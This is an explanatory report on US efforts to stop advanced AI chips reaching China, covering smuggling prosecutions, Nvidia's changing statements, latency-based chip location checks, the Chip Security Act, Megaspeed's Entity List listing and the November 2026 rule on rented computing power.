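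That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. This figure is the value of the orders, though news reports often treat all of it as smuggled. Prosecutors specifically say that servers worth at least $510 million reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. The charges came about ten months later, and about two years after the alleged scheme began.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial was due in November 2026, but the court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro for material that might help the defence (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty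 in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang remains at large.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen and a fugitive. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the conspirators worked partly for Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, and its customers. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) puts the number of servers at more than 1,000. One of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), and prosecutors allege that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. If prosecutors prove those ties, the case would support the security argument for export controls much better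 than Gatekeeper does, because military use is the danger BIS has cited since 2022.

### How investigators find out, and what they can prove

Smaller and newer cases follow a similar pattern. In October 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, on allegations that he sent more than $300 million of servers to China through third countries (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). Axelbank reported in December 2026 that a Tampa man who used a fake real estate office as cover had pleaded guilty in a $4 million chip-smuggling scheme (*Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips*).

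The evidence that prosecutors have described is mostly typical of smuggling cases, and none of it came from the chips themselves. In Gatekeeper, federal agents had detained a shipment, and Yuan allegedly discussed what story might get it released. The evidence in that case also included the bank transfers from China. In the Supermicro case, investigators obtained encrypted messages about quantities and destinations, along with security camera footage from a warehouse. Hsu's cooperation may lead to further charges, and Sun's plea could give prosecutors a witness against Liaw.

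Inspections worked poorly. Supermicro's compliance staff audited the Southeast Asian buyer in August 2025, about three months after the largest known shipments. Prosecutors say that the defendants had already filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas, and later used some of them to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection. An inspector who counts boxes and reads serial numbers can miss replicas, but one who switches the machines on and runs a calculation on them would be much harder to fool.

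ECRA makes only wilful violations a crime, so prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knew the export was unlawful. They must also establish where the goods went, but American investigators cannot search a data centre in China. Cases are therefore easier to prosecute when suspects have sent incriminating messages or an insider cooperates. There may be many other cases in which officials are fairly sure that chips were diverted but cannot prove who arranged it.

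BIS can act without waiting for a conviction, but suspending licences for China doesn't stop smugglers who never applied for them. To interrupt a route like the one in the Supermicro case, BIS has to restrict the seller, the intermediary buyer or the entire transit country. Broader restrictions affect more legitimate customers, and the November 2026 licence requirement is of the broadest kind, covering four entire Southeast Asian countries.

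BIS's resources also limit enforcement. Its budget is a fraction of the value of the trade it polices, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026). Prison sentences may not deter much either. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reported that a California court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in June 2026 for conspiring to export AI chips unlawfully. The maximum for conspiring to violate ECRA is 20 years.

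### How many chips get through

The prosecutions give a rough minimum for the scale of smuggling. Gatekeeper, the Lui case, the Tampa case and the $510 million of Supermicro servers add up to about $970 million. If everything the Southeast Asian company ordered went to China, the total is nearly $3 billion. At $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server, that comes to between 24,000 and 74,000 chips. The government seized some of these before they arrived, and much of the total still rests on allegations.

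Estimates of the whole trade are far less certain. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They had to rely on indirect evidence, such as press reports about smuggling networks. The top of their range is at least twenty times the bottom, so it can support almost any view of how well the controls work.

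Even the median would be about a sixth of the number of chips BIS approved for China in the six months to May 2026. On that estimate, licensing decisions can change China's supply by more than smuggling does. The comparison is rough, because most of the approved chips had not reached their buyers by autumn, and smugglers can bring in chips that no licence would cover. The Supermicro indictment, for example, lists Nvidia's B200, which is newer and faster than the H200.

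### Nvidia's change of position

Sellers know more than governments about who buys their chips, so their candour affects how soon diversion is discovered. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said publicly that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. He pointed out that the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tons, though weight is not much of an obstacle to smugglers who ship by commercial freight. Hsu later admitted that the Gatekeeper shipments had continued until that month, and prosecutors allege that the Supermicro scheme had its busiest weeks in the same month.

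Huang took a different position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He had resigned in November, and Nvidia's board had reinstated him ten days before the hearing. He told the senators that he "regretfully" believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of repeatedly lying to justify sales to China (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

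The two statements do not prove that Huang lied, since Hsu's plea and the Supermicro indictment both came after May 2025 and he may not have known about either scheme. But "no evidence" was a confident claim about a trade that Nvidia had few ways to observe.

His written testimony is more careful. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) writes that he does not think the company supplied restricted chips to anyone it believed was a smuggler. He does not address whether the company was aware of a high probability that a buyer was a smuggler, which also counts as "knowledge" under the EAR. He adds that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and calls for a partnership with the government.

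### How a location check works

A location check is meant to reveal that a chip has moved, so that investigators do not have to wait for a bank record or an informant. A regulator can use any of three methods or combine them.

The simplest way to check where chips are is an inspection, in which someone visits the approved data centre, compares serial numbers with the sales records and, ideally, runs a test on the machines. Inspections are slow, need the host country's consent, and show only where the chips are on the day of the visit.

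A cheaper option is a company declaration, in which the owner periodically states where each chip is and accepts legal liability for a false answer. Declarations are useful with honest firms that keep poor records, and a false one can later support a prosecution. But they do little to stop a buyer who has been lying from the start.

The most technical method measures signal delay. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key sealed inside it and sends the result back. The server checks the signature to confirm that the reply came from this chip, and measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. Because the signal has to go there and back, the chip can be at most about 100 km from the server for each millisecond of the round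 trip.

If a server in Singapore gets a correct reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

| Round trip to Singapore | Greatest possible distance | What the reply establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | The chip is in or near Singapore, and not as far away as Kuala Lumpur |
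| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | It could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, but not in Hong Kong or mainland China |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | It could be in Hong Kong or Shenzhen |

The holder of a chip can make it seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. Relaying the message through a computer in Singapore does not help, because the message still has to travel to the chip and back. The method depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could answer from anywhere.

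The main practical problem is that ordinary network delays can cause false alarms. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds time, so a chip located lawfully in Jakarta, about 900 km from Singapore, might well take longer than 10 milliseconds to reply to a server there. A regulator can reduce false alarms by placing more servers close to the approved sites. A server in Hanoi would need a much tighter limit than one in Singapore, because a chip in the Chinese city of Nanning, only about 330 km away, could reply to it within 10 milliseconds.

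A forbidden customer may still be using a chip that passes the location check. The signal doesn't show who is logged in or what they are computing, so it cannot detect a Chinese company renting time on a machine in Malaysia. A chip that sends no reply may be in Shenzhen, in a crate, or broken. A missing reply is therefore a reason for an inspector to visit, but it would be weak evidence in court.

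The check would still have caused problems for the conspirators in the Supermicro case, as prosecutors describe it. A non-working replica cannot sign a random number, and any reply the real servers sent from China would have taken too long to arrive.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory. The bill's original text gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on the chips it covered. It also required exporters to report promptly any credible information that a chip was not at the location given on its licence application. Such a report could give BIS a reason to suspend further shipments well before a criminal case was ready.

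The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Its main provision, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give Commerce a year after the law takes effect to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion. The requirement would apply only "to the maximum extent practicable" and only to techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect.

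The term "mechanism" includes both signals from the chip and periodic on-site audits, and Commerce may choose which to require. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. The objection is sound, given the warehouse of replicas. Under this version, Commerce could comply by requiring little more than the kind of audit that smugglers have already tried to cheat.

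The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). On 8 December negotiators released the text of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that it contains the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills, and cites Bloomberg's report that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The text was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, and both chambers still had to hold final votes (Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport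 till Kina* (2026)).

The industry's main objection is that tracking may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him otherwise. He describes their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays his account from MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

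Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection of a private conversation is not strong evidence by itself. The two accounts may also concern different things. Engineers can build a chip that answers a signed message, and nobody disputes the physics of the delay. Running the system across millions of chips whose owners may be hostile, with few enough false alarms for BIS to follow up, is harder. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location verification would be unreliable and ineffective at that scale.

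The Center also warns that a compulsory mechanism could give attackers a way in. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, in which an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in 1994. The comparison fits a mechanism that could disable a chip remotely better than it fits a simple location check, which needs no access to the owner's data. Foster plans a bill that comes closer to remote disabling, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate, verified before they could connect. A suspension could then apply to machines already abroad, but a stolen key or a software fault would become much more dangerous. Foreign buyers might object even to a simple location check, since Chinese regulators have already challenged Nvidia over alleged security holes in the H20.

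### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across several data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate appearance, the company said that it would tighten its export safeguards (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026)). It will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool will verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

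This is better evidence of feasibility than Foster's conversation, because Nvidia is unlikely to impose on its own customers a tool that it thinks cannot work. But a neocloud that depends on Nvidia for its next order has good reason to cooperate. A buyer who intends to disappear with the chips would be a harder test. Nvidia's main sanction is to stop supplying the customer, which amounts to a private suspension without the appeals that BIS must offer. The requirement also doesn't cover middlemen like the one who supplied the Gatekeeper network, who was inside the United States and did not claim to run a cloud.

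## Megaspeed: from suspected diversion to the Entity List

In June 2025 Nvidia itself suspended sales to one of its largest Asian customers, Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power for training AI models. American officials suspected Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but the Commerce Department did not put the company on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, seventeen months after Nvidia's suspension. The department based the listing on the risk of diversion and did not claim to have proved that any had occurred.

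### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed began in September 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). In November 2023 a new Singapore company, Swiftdata, became its sole owner. Bloomberg, which Liang cites, found that Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, and called Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. At $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server's cost, that would be about 115,000 chips.

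The purchases could have broken American rules in two ways. Megaspeed might have sent the chips on to China, the plainest form of diversion, or it might really have been a Chinese company. Before November 2026, a Singaporean firm could generally buy advanced chips for a data centre in Malaysia without an American licence, but a firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China could not. Who controlled Megaspeed therefore mattered even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

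Public evidence about who controls Megaspeed is unclear. Bloomberg described the company as a spin-off of a Chinese gaming business. In a letter released by his office (2025), Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, described 7Road as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government and said Megaspeed's executives worked mostly from China. Singapore's company register lists Tan Yong Pong as the sole director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata. Liang could not establish where Tan was, and *The Straits Times* found an interior design firm at Swiftdata's registered address.

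### From suspicion to a criminal investigation

Most of the official chronology comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), which the two departments issued on 17 November to correct what they called inaccurate reporting. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after it found suspicious activity while monitoring chip diversion. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Jensen Huang made his "no evidence" statement about diversion that month, but the published dates do not show whether he spoke before or after the request, or whether he knew about the request.

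In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company in person and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the departments describe as its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments have not published what the inspectors found.

Nvidia says it chose to stop selling to Megaspeed, while Cotton wrote that Megaspeed stopped ordering once Malaysia and Singapore began to crack down on smuggling. Both could be true, but only Nvidia's version would show that a seller can act on suspicion before its government does. Even that would be weak evidence of what sellers do unprompted, because Nvidia acted after federal investigators had asked for its records.

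The *New York Times* reported on Megaspeed on 9 October 2025. Four days later Cotton wrote to ask the Commerce Department to investigate the company, which the department had been doing since the previous year. According to the letter, the newspaper had traced chips through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under American sanctions, and through nearly empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore. American officials had also found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre.

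These are allegations from a newspaper, passed on by a senator, and they don't all support the same conclusion. Unopened boxes could mean that someone planned to ship the chips onward, or that the data centre wasn't ready for them. Either way, those chips had not reached China when the officials saw them. The Inspur connection is more worrying, because a buyer with nothing to hide had little reason to involve a sanctioned company.

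Prosecutors in the Supermicro case have since alleged that the conspirators worked partly for Megaspeed, which is not a defendant. If proven at trial, the allegation would connect Megaspeed to actual shipments to China, a connection BIS did not make when it listed the company.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all American and local laws on shipments of advanced technology, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). On 12 November 2026 it announced that an American law firm would inventory all its graphics processors and check its compliance with export controls. The inventory could do much to clear the company, provided that the lawyers also run the machines to rule out replicas like those alleged in the Supermicro case. It would not show who controls Megaspeed or who has been renting its chips.

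### A listing based on risk

BIS gave its reason in one sentence of the filing, Federal Register document 2026-23999. It cited a "significant risk" that the companies were already helping, or would later help, to divert advanced chips and servers to users or uses that the United States had not authorised. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not identify any chips that had reached such users, or any route they might have taken.

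The wording follows the legal test for listing a company, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set out in an earlier round of listings. Officials need reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that the company has been involved, is involved or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities against American security or foreign policy interests. The bureau could therefore lawfully list a company that had never diverted a chip if its ownership, customers and shipping arrangements created a significant risk of diversion.

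Listing Megaspeed required much less proof than convicting it would. Prosecutors would have to prove a wilful violation beyond reasonable doubt, probably with evidence from inside China. The committee of officials that listed it needed only a reasonable belief about the future, and BIS did not have to publish the facts behind that belief or invite comments first. The filing also includes the standard wording that the US government has determined the companies to be "acting contrary to" its security or foreign policy interests. Read alone, this wording suggests that BIS found more than it did.

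A good argument for such a low threshold is that by the time investigators can prove diversion, the chips are in China and no order will bring them back. A government that had to wait for proof could punish smugglers but would rarely stop them. But the low threshold hurts innocent companies, because they can't easily rebut facts they haven't seen. Even proving that they have done nothing wrong wouldn't be enough to show that they pose no risk.

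But this argument depends on officials acting early, and here they did not. BIS used a test designed for urgent action against a company it had been investigating for about two years and had inspected seventeen months before. The low threshold is harder to defend after so much time, unless officials still could not determine where the chips were. That would suggest that even an in-person inspection with local police can fail to establish their location.

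### What happens to the chips Megaspeed already has

Megaspeed may keep running the machines it owns, and the listing itself does not stop it from renting them out. But the company now needs a licence to receive any item subject to the EAR, including many ordinary American products that otherwise need no licence for Singapore. BIS will review applications under a presumption of denial.

The equipment will therefore become harder to maintain. Listed companies struggle to get spare parts and updates for machines they already run (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). When a graphics processor or network card fails, an American supplier needs a licence to replace it, and so does a foreign supplier if the part is subject to the EAR. Some software will probably remain available, because the EAR generally do not cover programs published for anyone to download. The effect on a working data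 centre is gradual, and it might take years to put a large one out of action.

Megaspeed may lose customers before its hardware fails. Liang reports that BIS treats any dealing with a listed company as a "red flag" and advises American firms to be careful. A bank or cloud customer with American business might well decide that dealing with Megaspeed is not worth the trouble, even where no rule forbids it.

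To take stronger action, Washington needs the cooperation of the countries where the machines are. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November that investigations into Megaspeed were continuing and that his government was in discussions with the Americans. He did not want companies to use Singapore as "a conduit" around American export controls. Singapore had already acted, with its police joining the inspection in June 2025. But most of Megaspeed's known subsidiaries are in Malaysia and Thailand, where Singaporean police have no authority.

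### Why the listing took so long

Several officials and legislators blame the Commerce Department for the delay. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska who had pressed for the listing, said on the day of the filing that the departments of State, Treasury and War (formerly Defense) had supported it and that Commerce still owed Congress an explanation. Stanciuc reports that four departments had wanted Megaspeed listed for months. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that "commerce has the pen", meaning it controls the drafting. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington, also challenged Commerce's handling of the case.

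Axios reported on 11 November that Bessent had confronted Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, about the matter at a White House meeting. Commerce denies that this happened. The two departments were at odds that month over who was making export policy. When BIS announced its new rule on remote access and diversion on 15 November, it said, unusually for an agency, that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)).

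The committee's procedures make the delay more puzzling. The End-User Review Committee, which Commerce chairs, needs only a majority to add a company, and State, Treasury and War would have had three of the five votes. It must vote on a proposal within 30 days unless every member agrees to postpone. If Ricketts is right about the other departments, either nobody made a formal proposal, or every member agreed to postpone the vote, or Commerce was slow to publish a decision already made. The committee does not publish its votes, so outsiders can't tell which. In the first two cases, the other departments would share responsibility for the delay.

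One innocent explanation is that Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Prosecutors often dislike parallel investigations, which can alert suspects or produce conflicting witness statements. But Megaspeed had known about the investigation since agents interviewed its chief executive in June 2025, so a listing would have revealed little. BIS also listed the company while the criminal investigation was still going on, which suggests that a listing had been compatible with the investigation all along.

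A broader halt in new listings explains more of the delay. BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the slowest pace since 2008, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Megaspeed was the first addition in more than a year, according to a Reuters report cited in Faisal's *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (2026). The halt began at about the time Washington and Beijing reached a trade truce, and the timing suggests that officials may have avoided new listings to protect it. Special treatment for Megaspeed or Nvidia is less likely to be the main cause, since every other candidate for the list waited too.

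Publicity probably prompted BIS to add Megaspeed to the Entity List in November. No new evidence about the chips had become public while the decision was pending.

How much harm the delay did depends on what Megaspeed could still buy. Nvidia's "no sell" list bound Nvidia but not the resellers and server makers that also handle its chips. Faisal found that Nvidia's online directory still showed Megaspeed as an official cloud partner on 24 November 2026, the day after the listing. A reseller who checked both that directory and the Entity List during the seventeen-month delay would have found no warning. But BIS may have sent private is-informed letters to the main suppliers, and nobody has shown publicly that Megaspeed obtained more Nvidia chips after June 2025.

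### Why BIS named seven companies

One of the seven listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, although the seven are often described as Megaspeed and six affiliates. Apex had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries. Bot Mutiny reports that Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will use every legal avenue to protect its rights. American courts are unlikely to offer much help after the *Changji Esquel* ruling. BIS had earlier approved chip sales to Alibaba itself, and the listing of Apex does not extend to its parent.

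BIS had to name each company because the Affiliates Rule, which would have covered some of them automatically, was suspended. Under the rule, as described in the Federal Register, the restrictions on listed parties also apply to any company in which they hold at least 50%, directly or through other companies. Their shares are added together, so a firm with one listed owner holding 30% and another holding 20% would be covered. Without the rule, a subsidiary that BIS has not named is legally a separate company, however closely its listed parent controls it.

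BIS published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025 and suspended it on 10 November, after trade talks with China. The rule was due to return automatically on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS listed Megaspeed two weeks after extending the suspension, so the rule was not in force at the time.

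The extension is part of the same truce. BIS gave no reason for it, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links it to the trade talks. China matched it by suspending its own export controls on 16 American companies and organisations for another two months from 10 November, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Whether the rule returns in January seems to depend more on the trade talks than on what listed companies are doing with their subsidiaries.

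The table shows what the Affiliates Rule would have added if BIS had listed only Megaspeed International.

| Company | Country in the listing | Relation to Megaspeed | Would the Affiliates Rule have covered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiftdata | Singapore | Parent, owning all of it | No, because the rule does not extend from a company to its owners |
| MSFusion | Malaysia | Subsidiary | Yes, if Megaspeed owns at least half |
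| Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Subsidiary | Yes, if Megaspeed owns at least half |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Subsidiary | Yes, if Megaspeed owns at least half |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Thailand | Subsidiary | Yes, if Megaspeed owns at least half |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions | Singapore | Alibaba subsidiary with a financial link to Speedmatrix | No, because Megaspeed does not own it |

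If the rule had been in force, BIS could have covered Megaspeed and probably all four of its subsidiaries by listing only Swiftdata. Apex would still have needed its own entry.

Listing companies by name has an advantage over ownership rules, because an exporter can check a name in seconds but may be unable to find out who owns a private company in Malaysia. BIS also gave "7Road International" as an alias for the Singaporean and Thai companies, which helps sellers who know the group by its old name. But officials can get names and countries wrong. Malaysia recognises only two of the three companies that BIS listed there, according to the Taiwanese report *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (蕃新聞, 2026). The company it does not recognise may be PT Megaspeed International, since "PT" is the usual abbreviation for an Indonesian limited company.

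A list of names is also easy to evade while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, because Megaspeed's owner could register a new, unlisted subsidiary. A seller would still need a licence if a listed company were a party to the deal, for instance as the final user of the chips, but the seller would have to know that the company was involved. CSIS similarly argues that procurement networks keep moving to new intermediaries, so a list that has stopped growing covers fewer and fewer of the relevant companies.

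The rule also imposes a burden, mostly the work of investigating who owns customers. BIS estimated that suspending it for a year would reduce licence applications by only 245. That figure probably understates the effect on trade, because many sellers would rather drop a customer whose ownership is unclear than apply for a licence that officials will probably refuse.

### How Megaspeed could get off the list

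A listed company can ask the End-User Review Committee in writing to remove or change its entry, and must give its reasons. BIS estimates that a request takes about 15 hours to prepare. That may be realistic in a case of mistaken identity, but Megaspeed would first have to account for billions of dollars of hardware. Removal needs a unanimous vote, so any of the departments that reportedly pushed for the listing could block it.

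A request to change an entry might be more likely to succeed than a request to remove it. Megaspeed could, for example, ask for a more lenient review policy on spare parts while the restrictions on new chips stayed in place. Each of the seven companies has its own entry and can make its own case. Apex could argue that it only provided finance, which it could do without having to prove where Megaspeed's chips are.

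BIS can remove companies from the Entity List quickly. In November 2025 it removed a Chinese entity linked to Arrow Electronics, an American distributor of electronic parts, about a month after the last round of additions. Arrow had received permission to resume normal business ten days after it took action, according to 财新网's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025). Arrow was a well-known American company whose managers BIS could contact, whereas Megaspeed has one director, whom reporters could not find. Megaspeed's most useful evidence would be the inventory its lawyers have promised.

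## Rented chips and diversion through third countries: the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company can use advanced American chips without smuggling them. It can buy them through a foreign subsidiary for a data centre abroad, or rent time on chips that someone else owns. Renting leaves no suspicious shipment for customs officers to find, because the chips stay where the seller sent them, for example in Malaysia, while engineers in Shenzhen log in over the internet. American export rules generally allowed this until November 2026.

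BIS filed a rule against the practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies even though BIS may still revise it after public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The rule created two licence requirements that news reports sometimes confuse. The data centre control applies anywhere in the world, depending on who the customers are. The country requirement covers chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

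### The dispute over foreign subsidiaries

On 17 November 2023 BIS began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the company was a subsidiary or otherwise operated elsewhere. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule made this requirement, for the most powerful chips, part of a new worldwide licence requirement in a different section of the EAR. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and exporters could not tell whether BIS had also stopped enforcing the older requirement for those chips.

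BIS answered more than a year later, on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It said the older requirement still applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule, and the non-enforcement policy covered only sales to other buyers.

Observers disagreed about whether there had been a loophole for BIS to close. *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026), a Reuters report carried by NTD, described a "potential loophole" that the Commerce Department had created. The analyst Chris McGuire argued that BIS needed to issue the guidance only because it had stopped enforcing some of its controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole*. The law firm Crowell & Moring took a middle view in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), writing that the guidance "closes an ambiguity".

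BIS is probably right on the law. Both the old section and the new one required a licence for these sales, so a seller who shipped without one broke the rules under either text. GAO's decision also supports BIS's position. Rosenbaum and Levitt explain in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the decision meant the non-enforcement announcement could not formally take effect without going to Congress.

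A control does little if sellers reasonably believe that the government has stopped applying it, and BIS acknowledged in the guidance that exporters had been asking about this. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove that a seller who relied on BIS's own press release had wilfully violated the control. Chinese buyers could still exploit this gap in enforcement, even though the control remained law.

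Asia Times reported that Chinese firms bought high-end Nvidia processors through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. Tom's Hardware relayed a claim that they had obtained hundreds of thousands of advanced chips this way, while NTD called the number unclear. If that claim is right, Chinese firms obtained more chips through these subsidiaries in about a year than the 140,000 that Grunewald and Fist estimated smugglers took into China in 2024.

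The guidance allowed "bona fide" data centre operators to keep using and servicing the machines they already had "until further notice", and it did not force anyone to give up chips. As Rosenbaum and Levitt point out, BIS did not define "bona fide", so it is unclear whether the term could include a Chinese subsidiary that had bought its chips without a licence.

### How the data centre control works

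The May guidance dealt only with chips that Chinese companies bought. A company that rents computing power receives no chip, and BIS had advised since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. The November rule therefore regulates the chip instead of the rental. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews applications case by case.

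Whether the control applies depends only on the customer's corporate home, even if the data centre is in Norway and the customer's engineers work in Singapore. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the control as applying to data centres in arms-embargoed countries. Such a control would be nearly pointless, because advanced chips already need a licence to go to those countries.

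The control also covers indirect access. If a data centre rents machines to a Singaporean cloud company, which then rents them to a Chinese developer, the data centre is still supplying the Chinese developer. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in Macau or a D:5 country.

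The rule covers AI chips, the computers and other products that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold as a separate component, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American chip remains controlled after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server. Exporters cannot rely on the usual *de minimis* rule, which exempts many foreign-made goods with only a small share of controlled American content.

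### The threshold in chips

Computing power counts as "significant" above an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (990 × 16). The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. Cottier and Bye estimate that each of Nvidia's newest widely sold chips is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, which implies a TPP of about 39,500, so roughly 300 chips would reach it. Nvidia sells many of these chips in racks of 72. On that estimate, an operator could supply Chinese customers with at most four racks without a licence.

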